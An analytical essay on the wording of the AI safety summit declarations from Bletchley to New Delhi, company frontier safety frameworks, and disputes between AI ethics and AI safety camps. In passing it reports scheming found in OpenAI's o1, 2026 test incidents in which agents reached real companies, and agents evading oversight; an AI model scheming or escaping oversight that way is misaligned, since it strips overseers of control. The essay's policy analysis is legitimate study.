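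In *Agreeing to Disagree* (2004), the legal scholar Michael Byers describes why negotiators use unclear wording. It lets every side claim victory at home, postpones a problem that nobody can yet solve, and softens defeat for a state that could not get what it wanted. In 1984 the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that "strategic ambiguity" inside companies can hold together people with different goals and make change easier, but that it also preserves privileged positions. Critics of the AI declarations worry mostly about that last effect.

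*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) counts the use of a word with several meanings as strategic if its misleading effects are foreseeable and institutions reward them, even when the speaker is sincere. This makes the charge much easier to prove because it requires no evidence of intent, but the charge then no longer distinguishes negotiators who are deliberately vague from those who are careless.

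Byers gives an example of evidence that vagueness was deliberate. In November 2002 the UN Security Council declared Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and warned of "serious consequences". Governments later disagreed about whether this had authorised the invasion of Iraq, but Byers concludes that they knew the text would support both readings. During eight weeks of negotiation, they had left out "all necessary means", the customary phrase for authorising force, and a requirement for a further Council decision, which several members wanted. For an earlier resolution, on territory that Israel had occupied in 1967, some delegates said openly that they would accept only one of the text's two language versions.

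The final text of an agreement is rarely enough to show that its vagueness was strategic. Suppose a summit host proposes that "developers must let a public body test every new model before release". One government wants this in law, while another has promised its companies that it will impose nothing. They settle on "developers should support appropriate testing". The first government's minister then announces a new era of testing, and the second's assures companies that nothing has changed. If the original draft and the objection survive, a critic can show that the vagueness was strategic. Without those records, the critic cannot rule out that tired officials wrote the sentence late at night, or that scientists did not know which tests to recommend.

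Few drafts of the AI declarations are public. The leaked Paris draft matched the final statement, so nobody weakened the text in the final eleven days, but the draft doesn't show what happened before then.

### Counting the words

The table below shows how often seven words appear in the UK government's published version of the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement, the statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris and the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The counts exclude titles, headings and lists of signatories. They include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based", but not "cybersecurity".

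| Word | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 18 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety | 12 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Security | 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Rights | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Bias | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voluntary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The Seoul text uses "risk" 22 times, the Paris text once, and the New Delhi text not at all. The later texts are about half as long as the Seoul one, which is too small a difference to explain the drop. Use of "rights" fell a year later, between Paris and New Delhi.

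The smaller numbers mean little on their own. The one use of "security" at Bletchley refers to food security, and Seoul's six include the name of the UN Security Council. One of Seoul's 20 uses of "safety" refers to social safety nets. "Rights" includes intellectual property rights in both Seoul and Paris. More importantly, a count gives a firm promise and a passing mention the same weight. Ministers in Seoul never wrote "catastrophic", yet they were more specific about "severe" risks than governments at any other summit.

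The increasing use of "voluntary" does not mean that governments' legal duties weakened between Bletchley and New Delhi. All four texts are political declarations with no penalties and no court to enforce them. The New Delhi declaration is the clearest of the four on this point because it repeatedly describes its commitments as voluntary, which weakens the accusation that its drafters hid how little they had promised.

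The New Delhi text largely lacks the vocabulary of both camps. It contains none of the ethics camp's usual words for harm, such as "discrimination", "fairness", "privacy" and "accountability", and none of the safety camp's terms "misuse", "control", "oversight" and "frontier". More of the ethics camp's subject matter remains. The signatories discuss affordable access to AI, its growing demands on energy and natural resources, and the retraining of workers, but they present these mostly as things to provide or improve. For example, they mention teaching workers new skills but not the firing of workers by algorithms. The safety camp's subject matter appears only in the references to secure and robust AI.

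### Terms that nobody defined

The UK government has defined "frontier AI" in two ways. In September 2023, when ministers gave the name to a task force, it meant highly capable models "which could have dangerous capabilities" severe enough to threaten public safety. By the summit, it meant models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The first definition is hard to use in a rule about which models to test, because nobody knows for certain whether a model qualifies until someone has tested it. Under the second, a model stops qualifying once competitors overtake it. OpenAI's o1 lost its frontier status this way long ago, even though it can still do everything it did before.

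Most academic critics object to what the term "frontier AI" suggests. Jack Stilgoe, a researcher on responsible AI who took part in the Bletchley summit, complained that OpenAI had coined it and that government had let industry set the agenda. But the phrase is older, and news outlets including China Daily were using it in 2018 for cutting-edge research, with no hint of danger. Schneier on Security's *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) objects to the metaphor of the American frontier, where land grabs and gold rushes gave people permission to exploit whatever they found. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argues for rejecting the term. These are good reasons to choose another term, but unpleasant associations don't make a term imprecise.

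A changing definition is also defensible, because a fixed threshold, though clearer, could soon cover the wrong models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published this November, still defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. It says the boundary shifts with technical progress and with the tools and permissions a system receives.

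The word "safety" is harder to defend. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, researchers have not agreed on what the field covers. Some include any work that reduces harm from AI, while others mean catastrophic risks from future systems. The paper favours the broad meaning, under which bias and privacy belong to AI safety. The governments at Bletchley used the word in more than one way. They listed "safety" next to fairness, bias mitigation and privacy, as if it were separate from them, and then wrote that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier. A minister could therefore tell a civil-rights group that AI safety covers discrimination, and tell a security official that it means dangerous models.

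Officials and researchers also confuse safety with security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) proposes keeping "safety" for unintentional failures and "security" for deliberate attacks. By that standard, the misuse half of the Bletchley agenda was about security from the beginning, which gives some support to Ian Hogarth's claim about the British institute's original focus. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* argues that people mistake safety for the reliability of a model, when safety depends on the whole system in which an organisation uses that model.

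LaCroix and colleagues find a similar double meaning in "alignment", which the Bletchley signatories also used. To the public, the word suggests harmony between machines and human values. Developers usually measure something much narrower, such as whether a model's answers match the preferences of the people who rated them. A company can benefit from the reassuring meaning and fall back on the technical one when challenged, which LaCroix and colleagues call "glosslighting". Their examples come mainly from researchers and companies, so they show how the word can mislead but not why diplomats chose it.

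All four texts use "trustworthy", but none defines it. A trade union can take it to mean fair, a safety researcher can take it to mean controllable, and a software company may take it to mean only that customers should be willing to buy its product. This ambiguity probably helps explain why the word survived when "risk" and "rights" did not.

### "As appropriate" and "take note of"

At Bletchley, governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. The words "as appropriate" qualify only the commitment to act. The governments used that phrase three times and "where appropriate" twice, without saying who would judge what was appropriate. Such wording can be reasonable, since a country with no advanced AI developers may have little to act on, but it gives the same freedom to a country that has several.

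The signatories of the New Delhi declaration "take note of" something six times, a phrase that signals neither approval nor disapproval in United Nations usage. They took note of, among other things, a charter on spreading access to AI, a network of scientific institutions and a playbook on training workers, all products of the summit itself. Governments could thus endorse the declaration without endorsing these products. They used the warmer verb "recognize" for the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of testing tools and technical resources. It is unknown whether anyone bargained over the difference, as negotiators did in 1979.

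### The Seoul thresholds

The best way to test these texts is to check a promise that had a deadline. In Seoul, ministers said they planned to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would become severe without adequate safeguards. They said they would work with companies, academics and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

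A government could do almost everything in that sentence by holding a few meetings. British ministers made it sound firmer. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said companies would set the levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would decide where risks become severe. This fits the pattern Byers describes, in which governments agree to a cautious text abroad and present it as a victory at home. Still, the ministers had named a task and a date, so anyone could see that they missed the deadline.

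Governments brought no shared thresholds to Paris. The signatories there noted the earlier voluntary commitments but did not mention thresholds or set a new date. The New Delhi declaration does not mention thresholds either. Scientific uncertainty may explain why ministers had not agreed on thresholds after nine months, but it does not explain why they stopped asking for them.

### What the companies delivered

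The companies' commitments were more specific. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and the total later rose to 20. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main terms. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks became "intolerable", and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish, in time for the Paris summit, safety frameworks explaining how they would do this.

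The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, checked the first 16 signatories after the deadline. It found that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Midas Project's own announcement (2025) named Meta, xAI and Mistral among the companies that had not fully met the commitments. By late 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had still published no framework, including all three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

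*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the other 12 on 65 criteria, mostly taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a lack of scientific knowledge cannot explain all of the shortfall.

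Many of the low scores come from vague wording. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Most used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable". Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Measures against loss of control were the weakest area of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%.

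There are reasons to treat these scores with some caution. The researchers work for SaferAI, which had proposed the standard they used, and one of them, Siméon Campos, had publicly criticised the Paris summit. They judged what companies had written, which may differ from what companies do, and some firms may have improved their frameworks since. Stelling and colleagues also accept that leaving room for discretion may be sensible when the science is young. But a company that keeps this discretion can still say who will decide and on what evidence.

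Because governments never defined what counts as a severe risk, each company could choose its own definition, and outsiders had no common standard for judging whether those definitions were strict enough. Even a clear promise is hard to check from outside. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, although Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, have agreed to commission reviews.

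The frameworks have nevertheless acquired some legal force. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to submit one. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues warn that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, because a company that promises only to "consider" a pause cannot easily break its word. Regulators could reduce the problem by setting minimum content for the frameworks, as the European code does.

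### The case for vague texts

Defenders of vague declarations can point to the list of signatories. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, attended the Seoul summit without signing the ministers' much more specific statement, and then signed the broader texts in Paris and New Delhi. The number of signatory states also rose sharply after Seoul. In *The benefits of norm ambiguity*, Widmaier and Glanville use cases of humanitarian intervention to argue that an unclear norm can help states reach consensus and even comply. Vagueness also suits countries that buy technology from rival powers. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), such states may deliberately avoid clear commitments to keep access to several suppliers.

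The pattern suggests that specific wording discourages China from signing, but four summits are too few to prove it. China has not said that the thresholds or the paragraph on evading oversight kept it from signing in Seoul. The United States fits the theory badly, because it signed the specific Seoul text and refused the vague Paris one, reportedly over the parts that were clear.

The defence is stronger on institutions. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes the Bletchley summit as the start of an iterative process of building consensus. The signatories agreed on little more than the need to understand the risks together, but that was enough to support Yoshua Bengio's scientific report. In Seoul, ministers planned for their institutes to share methods, and six months later the institutes launched an international network. Britain could have created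 its own testing body without a declaration, so the summit deserves only part of the credit for the later detailed findings on deception and monitoring.

Governments at Bletchley also combined a broad declaration, which kept China involved, with a more definite agreement among a smaller group. On the second day, according to the UK government (2023), ten countries and the European Union, but not China, joined leading developers in a separate statement on testing the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks. The hosts in Paris and New Delhi could have tried the same approach with thresholds.

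### Was the New Delhi text too generic to protect anyone?

*Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, by Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, makes a general complaint about frontier AI policy that governments spoke of a historic transformation, then produced voluntary commitments and light-touch institutes that seemed far too small for the problem. In the case of New Delhi, the complaint is that the declaration is too generic to protect anyone. This is true, but nearly as true of the other three declarations. For example, a job applicant rejected by biased software could not have sued under the Bletchley Declaration either.

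Non-binding wording can still be useful later. Bengio and colleagues cited the Bletchley Declaration to justify the scope of their 2026 report. The applicant's union could remind the British government that it had called bias mitigation urgent. The New Delhi declaration contains no sentence that either could cite.

The evidence that the declaration's drafters were deliberately vague is circumstantial. They had three earlier declarations to draw on, yet avoided "risk" and "safety" throughout, which can hardly be an accident. The omission resembles the missing phrase in the resolution on Iraq. But omitting a subject is different from being vague about it, and much of the declaration is quite specific about the voluntary projects it lists. The charge fits best where the declaration comes closest to discussing danger, in its reference to "potential security aspects". That phrase could cover hacking,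 weapons or loss of control, and nobody is obliged to determine which. The United States, China and Russia could all endorse it, but no published draft shows that any of them asked for it. Companies also benefited from the wording, but that does not show they asked for it either.

Constructive ambiguity is supposed to keep a difficult question open until the parties are ready to answer it. The Bletchley signatories did this by setting a research agenda and agreeing to meet again, and the Seoul ministers by setting a deadline. In New Delhi, governments kept no question about dangerous AI open. Byers also warns that an unclear text can favour one side in the next negotiation, because talks start from the existing text. On security, the New Delhi text recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", so governments that want binding rules at the Geneva summit in June 2027 will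 start at a disadvantage.

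## Whether the two camps' criticisms can both be right

Ethics critics complained that governments paid too much attention to catastrophe in 2023, and safety advocates complained that governments paid too little in 2025. These complaints can both be right because they are about different texts. Someone could consistently think that loss of control took up too much of the Bletchley agenda and that leaders in Paris should not have left it out altogether.

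The evidence had also changed, though less than the texts had. By the Paris summit, outside testers had found simple forms of scheming in OpenAI's o1. But the first known cases of agents reaching real companies during tests date from May 2026, three months after the New Delhi summit, so critics cannot use them to condemn the Paris statement. A fairer complaint is that leaders in Paris stopped mentioning a danger that ministers had described carefully in Seoul nine months earlier, although the evidence for it had grown stronger.

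Some criticisms do contradict each other. Mark MacCarthy was glad that Paris had dropped fears of runaway AI, while Andrea Miotti of ControlAI objected that the statement omitted superintelligence. They cannot both be right about what leaders should have discussed in February 2025. Other charges compete with each other or support each other:

| Pair of charges | How they relate |
|---|---|
| Too much catastrophe at Bletchley; too little in Paris | Compatible, because they concern different texts |
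| Fear of runaway AI is a distraction; it belongs on the agenda | Contradictory, if they concern the same summit |
| Governments should do more about bias; they should do more about loss of control | Rivals wherever staff, money or legislative time is fixed |
| Companies promoted fear of catastrophe; companies had it removed | Rival explanations, unless companies mainly wanted to avoid legal duties |
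| A security focus neglects bias; it also neglects malfunctions with no human enemy | Mutually supporting |
| Industry captured the texts; drafters kept them vague | Mutually supporting, since vague texts suit companies that want no new duties |

Research on arguments about AI suggests that new evidence could settle some of the contradictions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. On existential risk, 82% of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments reached incompatible conclusions, compared with 37% on jobs. Yet the two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed about what AI could do at the time and that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI would improve and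 whether people could recover from its failures. Optimists and pessimists do not correspond exactly to the two camps, but the study shows why a reasonable person might change their mind between 2023 and 2026.

### Ethics groups on Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit suggests that the two camps are not competing for a fixed amount of attention. Leaders there stopped talking about catastrophe, but Kak and Myers West, who jointly run the AI Now Institute and attended as delegates, were still dissatisfied. They supported France's plans for open AI in the public interest, but feared that "the false urgency of the global AI arms race" would eclipse them. They complained that most proposals for workers concerned retraining, while employers were already using AI to monitor staff and make jobs worse. They also thought the race drew attention away from what AI was being used for, the same objection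 that ethics critics had made to talk of extinction.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on automated decisions, was similarly disappointed. Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, welcomed the new attention to AI's environmental impact and some of the money for public interest projects. But they thought the summit had adopted Silicon Valley's belief that bigger models are better, and quoted President Macron's slogan for powering data centres with nuclear energy, "plug, baby, plug". They dismissed the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France announced at the summit, as window-dressing because its founding document created no enforceable obligations. The Wire's *Paris summit showed policymakers ignore AI harm* argues that leaders also ignored other harms, including racist predictive policing and welfare algorithms that deprive people of food and healthcare.

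Rights groups were harsher about the New Delhi summit. In Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026), Erika Guevara Rosas called the summits "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protection for rights. Amnesty had earlier documented an automated system in the Indian state of Telangana that excluded thousands of people from welfare, and Guevara Rosas said the summit had glossed over such concerns. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, wrote that the event "promises little more than spectacle", according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026).

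WITNESS, which helps people use video to document abuses, came closest to approving. Its *Trust in What We See* (2026) welcomed India's emphasis on development and access to computing power, but called it incomplete without human rights. It argued that rights create predictable legal obligations, whereas "safe and trusted AI" leaves room for interpretation. WITNESS also wrote that catastrophic risk had dominated Paris as well as Bletchley, but the Paris statement does not support that claim.

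These reactions count against the idea that one camp's loss is the other's gain. In Paris the ethics camp gained some favourable wording on market concentration, jobs and energy, but no enforceable rules. The New Delhi summit dropped most of each camp's vocabulary. Both summits did most to promote investment and adoption, which neither camp had asked for. Still, two summits cannot show what governments would have done about bias if they had never worried about catastrophe. The UK's testing institute, which dropped bias but kept its research on control, is a better example of a trade-off, though an unproven one.

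### When ordinary harms add up

Several researchers have tried to show that the two agendas belong together. In the most ambitious attempt, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two ways AI could end civilisation. A *decisive* catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent system pursues a harmful goal and nobody can stop it. An *accumulative* one builds up through smaller disruptions, which weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

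Her example, set in 2040, does not require a superintelligent machine. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and constant surveillance leads people to censor themselves. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust what they see or hear begin to riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

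Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that spread worldwide. The pandemic shows how quickly a shock can spread, but the world recovered from it, so it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting causes. She thinks the complexity makes her account more realistic, and calls for monitoring and computer simulations to test it. Until those tests are done, the accumulative scenario is speculative too, even though several of its ingredients already exist.

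If Kasirzadeh is right, a government that limits surveillance or manipulation also reduces existential risk, so work on present harms and work on catastrophe compete less than critics assume. But her theory ties the importance of present harms to their contribution to catastrophe. She accepts that not every social harm threatens civilisation, so biased hiring software matters to existential risk only if it helps to weaken society as a whole. The ethics camp holds that such software wrongs the applicants it unfairly rejects, whether or not it weakens society.

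### Other attempts to join the agendas

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, make the more modest claim that AI safety was never only about extinction. They warn that presenting it as if it were excludes researchers with other motives, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt the predictions resist safety measures in general. To show how broad the field is, they searched academic databases on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. They found 2,783 papers, kept the 383 that were relevant, and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with AI that fails on noisy or unusual data, while the few papers on existential risk fell into the smallest group, on undesirable behaviour.

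The search partly determined this result. The search term "robust" brought in a great deal of ordinary engineering. The review also left out forums such as LessWrong and most papers without peer review, where much of the writing on catastrophe appears. Discrimination is not one of the eight types. The review shows that safety research extends well beyond extinction, but mostly towards reliable engineering rather than the ethics camp's main concerns.

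In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in July 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson noted that large companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that researchers should take a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a model together with the people and institutions around it. The test incidents of 2026 support their argument, since examining Anthropic's models alone would not have revealed the misunderstanding that left the models' internet connection open.

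In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) focus on the dispute between the two camps. They think the camps are partly stereotypes but that some differences are real. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build systems nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider the chance of this negligible in the foreseeable future. Safety researchers also tend to count the interests of as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are already worst off. Bristow and colleagues recommend putting separate teams within one institution, testing disputed claims together, and speaking up when the other side is right. They believe that only a minority oppose efforts to bring the camps together, but did not measure this.

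A later study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), suggests that most researchers ignore the dispute. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety, and had a language model judge how far each one engaged with the other field and combined the two. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 connected them, and 32 attacked the other side. Attacks were rare in both fields but more than four times as common in ethics papers as in safety papers. The researchers checked 272 of the classifications themselves, but this check was not fully independent because they revised some of their own scores after reading the model's reasons.

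### Objections to joining them

Some safety advocates think a broad definition of safety does harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction for more than a decade, told Albergotti for *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024) that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different projects and need different names. He suspected that researchers on bias wanted to broaden the term to stop work on extinction. Albergotti worried that disputes about "woke AI" would make work on bioweapons a partisan issue. He compared broadening the definition to making the US workplace safety agency also responsible for discrimination and carbon emissions.

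Nelson replied that AI safety had always covered a range of problems, and that the UK had narrowed it. She was right that company safety teams had long dealt with everyday harms, but that does not address the practical worry that an office with too many duties will do some badly. The separate teams that Bristow and colleagues suggest would address it better.

Ethics critics have objected to the joint label for other reasons. In a post that OODA Loop republished, the linguist Emily Bender rejected talk of a "schism" between the camps as ahistorical. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Brian Chen (2023) of Data & Society, an American research group, was wary even of the broad version of the label. He observed that US Vice President Kamala Harris mentioned harms to individuals and communities in a speech during the Bletchley summit, yet tied policy to "safe AI". Deepak P., who fears that discriminatory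 systems could pass as safe, would rather have companies disclose their code and training data, the goals they build into a system, and the reasons for each decision.

Both camps are right that different causes need different remedies. Operators need a shutdown switch for an agent that evades oversight, but the switch would not help a rejected job applicant, who needs an explanation and a way to appeal. Kasirzadeh, too, recommends separate remedies, with central control of the most advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of sector regulators to monitor how smaller harms accumulate.

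But separate remedies can interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic language have made models more biased against marginalised groups. A safety team could use such a method and never learn whom it had harmed. This is a good reason for the camps to work together on particular problems, which they can do without agreeing on a name or on the probability of extinction.

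### What both camps demand

Both camps want rules that bind companies. Amnesty International asks states for "binding guardrails", and safety campaigners want legal limits on the most powerful models. The principles in the New Delhi declaration are voluntary, so they meet neither demand.

The clearest example of cooperation came in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute announced. Its supporters include the safety campaigns ControlAI and Pause AI, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the main American union federation. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and now runs the Signal Foundation. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, says the coalition wrote the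 declaration's 33 principles in several workshops and ratified them in New Orleans.

The signatories want developers to be liable for defects, independent bodies to set safety standards, and companies to have no undue influence over the rules that govern them. They would also require companies to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, a present harm that safety campaigners and parents' groups could easily agree on.

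However, none of the declaration's principles deals with discrimination, police surveillance or AI's energy use. AI Now, AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty are not among the listed organisations, though this does not prove that they refused to sign. The endorsers range from the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck to Ralph Nader, and a principle on racial bias might have divided them. The declaration is therefore good evidence that safety campaigners can work with unions and consumer groups, but weaker evidence of an alliance with people who study bias.

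Independent testing has broader support. People from both camps signed the civil society letter after Bletchley that called for it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh closely examined 163 papers, and about three-quarters of those from each field dealt with what it takes to support a claim that AI is safe. The camps would still have to agree on what to test for.

Both camps also want people outside government and industry to have a say, but they mean different things by it. WITNESS wants groups that work with affected communities to help shape summit outcomes. Kak and Myers West go further and want workers to have "a decisive say in how, if at all" employers use AI. In October 2025, when prominent figures called for a ban on superintelligence, Bengio asked for the public to have a much stronger say in decisions about the future, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders,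 policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Meeting these demands would take separate institutions, such as a works council that can reject monitoring software and a national vote on superintelligence.

### Where they still part

The two camps have been divided over pausing AI development since March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed it, but Bristow and colleagues report that other researchers criticised it for neglecting harms already occurring. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) therefore has weak grounds for treating support for the moratorium as a sign of agreement between the two communities.

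The October 2025 statement went further than a pause. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, over 50,000 people endorsed its call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Ethics groups also want bans, but on particular uses. Amnesty would prohibit technologies that are incompatible with human rights and has long campaigned against facial recognition by police. A government could adopt both kinds of ban without contradiction. The difficulty is political, because a critic who thinks superintelligence is mostly hype may not want to sign a statement that takes it seriously.

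The camps differ on military use mainly in how much they ask for. Kak and Myers West objected to the prominence of military AI in Paris, which they thought would spread unreliable tools and enrich defence contractors. The Pro-Human declaration opposes designing AI so that it can control weapons of mass destruction but does not mention ordinary targeting systems. Some people who worry about catastrophe also want democracies to keep a military lead, which makes a common position harder to reach.

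The two camps conflict more directly over open models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run or change it. AI Now supports an open and decentralised AI ecosystem as a way to reduce the power of a few companies. Safety researchers tend to worry about misuse, because a developer cannot recall weights once other people have copied them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared how often papers that attacked, tolerated or connected the two fields raised each of 15 themes, and found a significant difference only for openness. The Pro-Human signatories call for an end to AI monopolies and for a reliable off-switch on powerful systems. Publishing weights would help to end monopolies but make an off-switch much harder to guarantee, and the signatories take no position on it.
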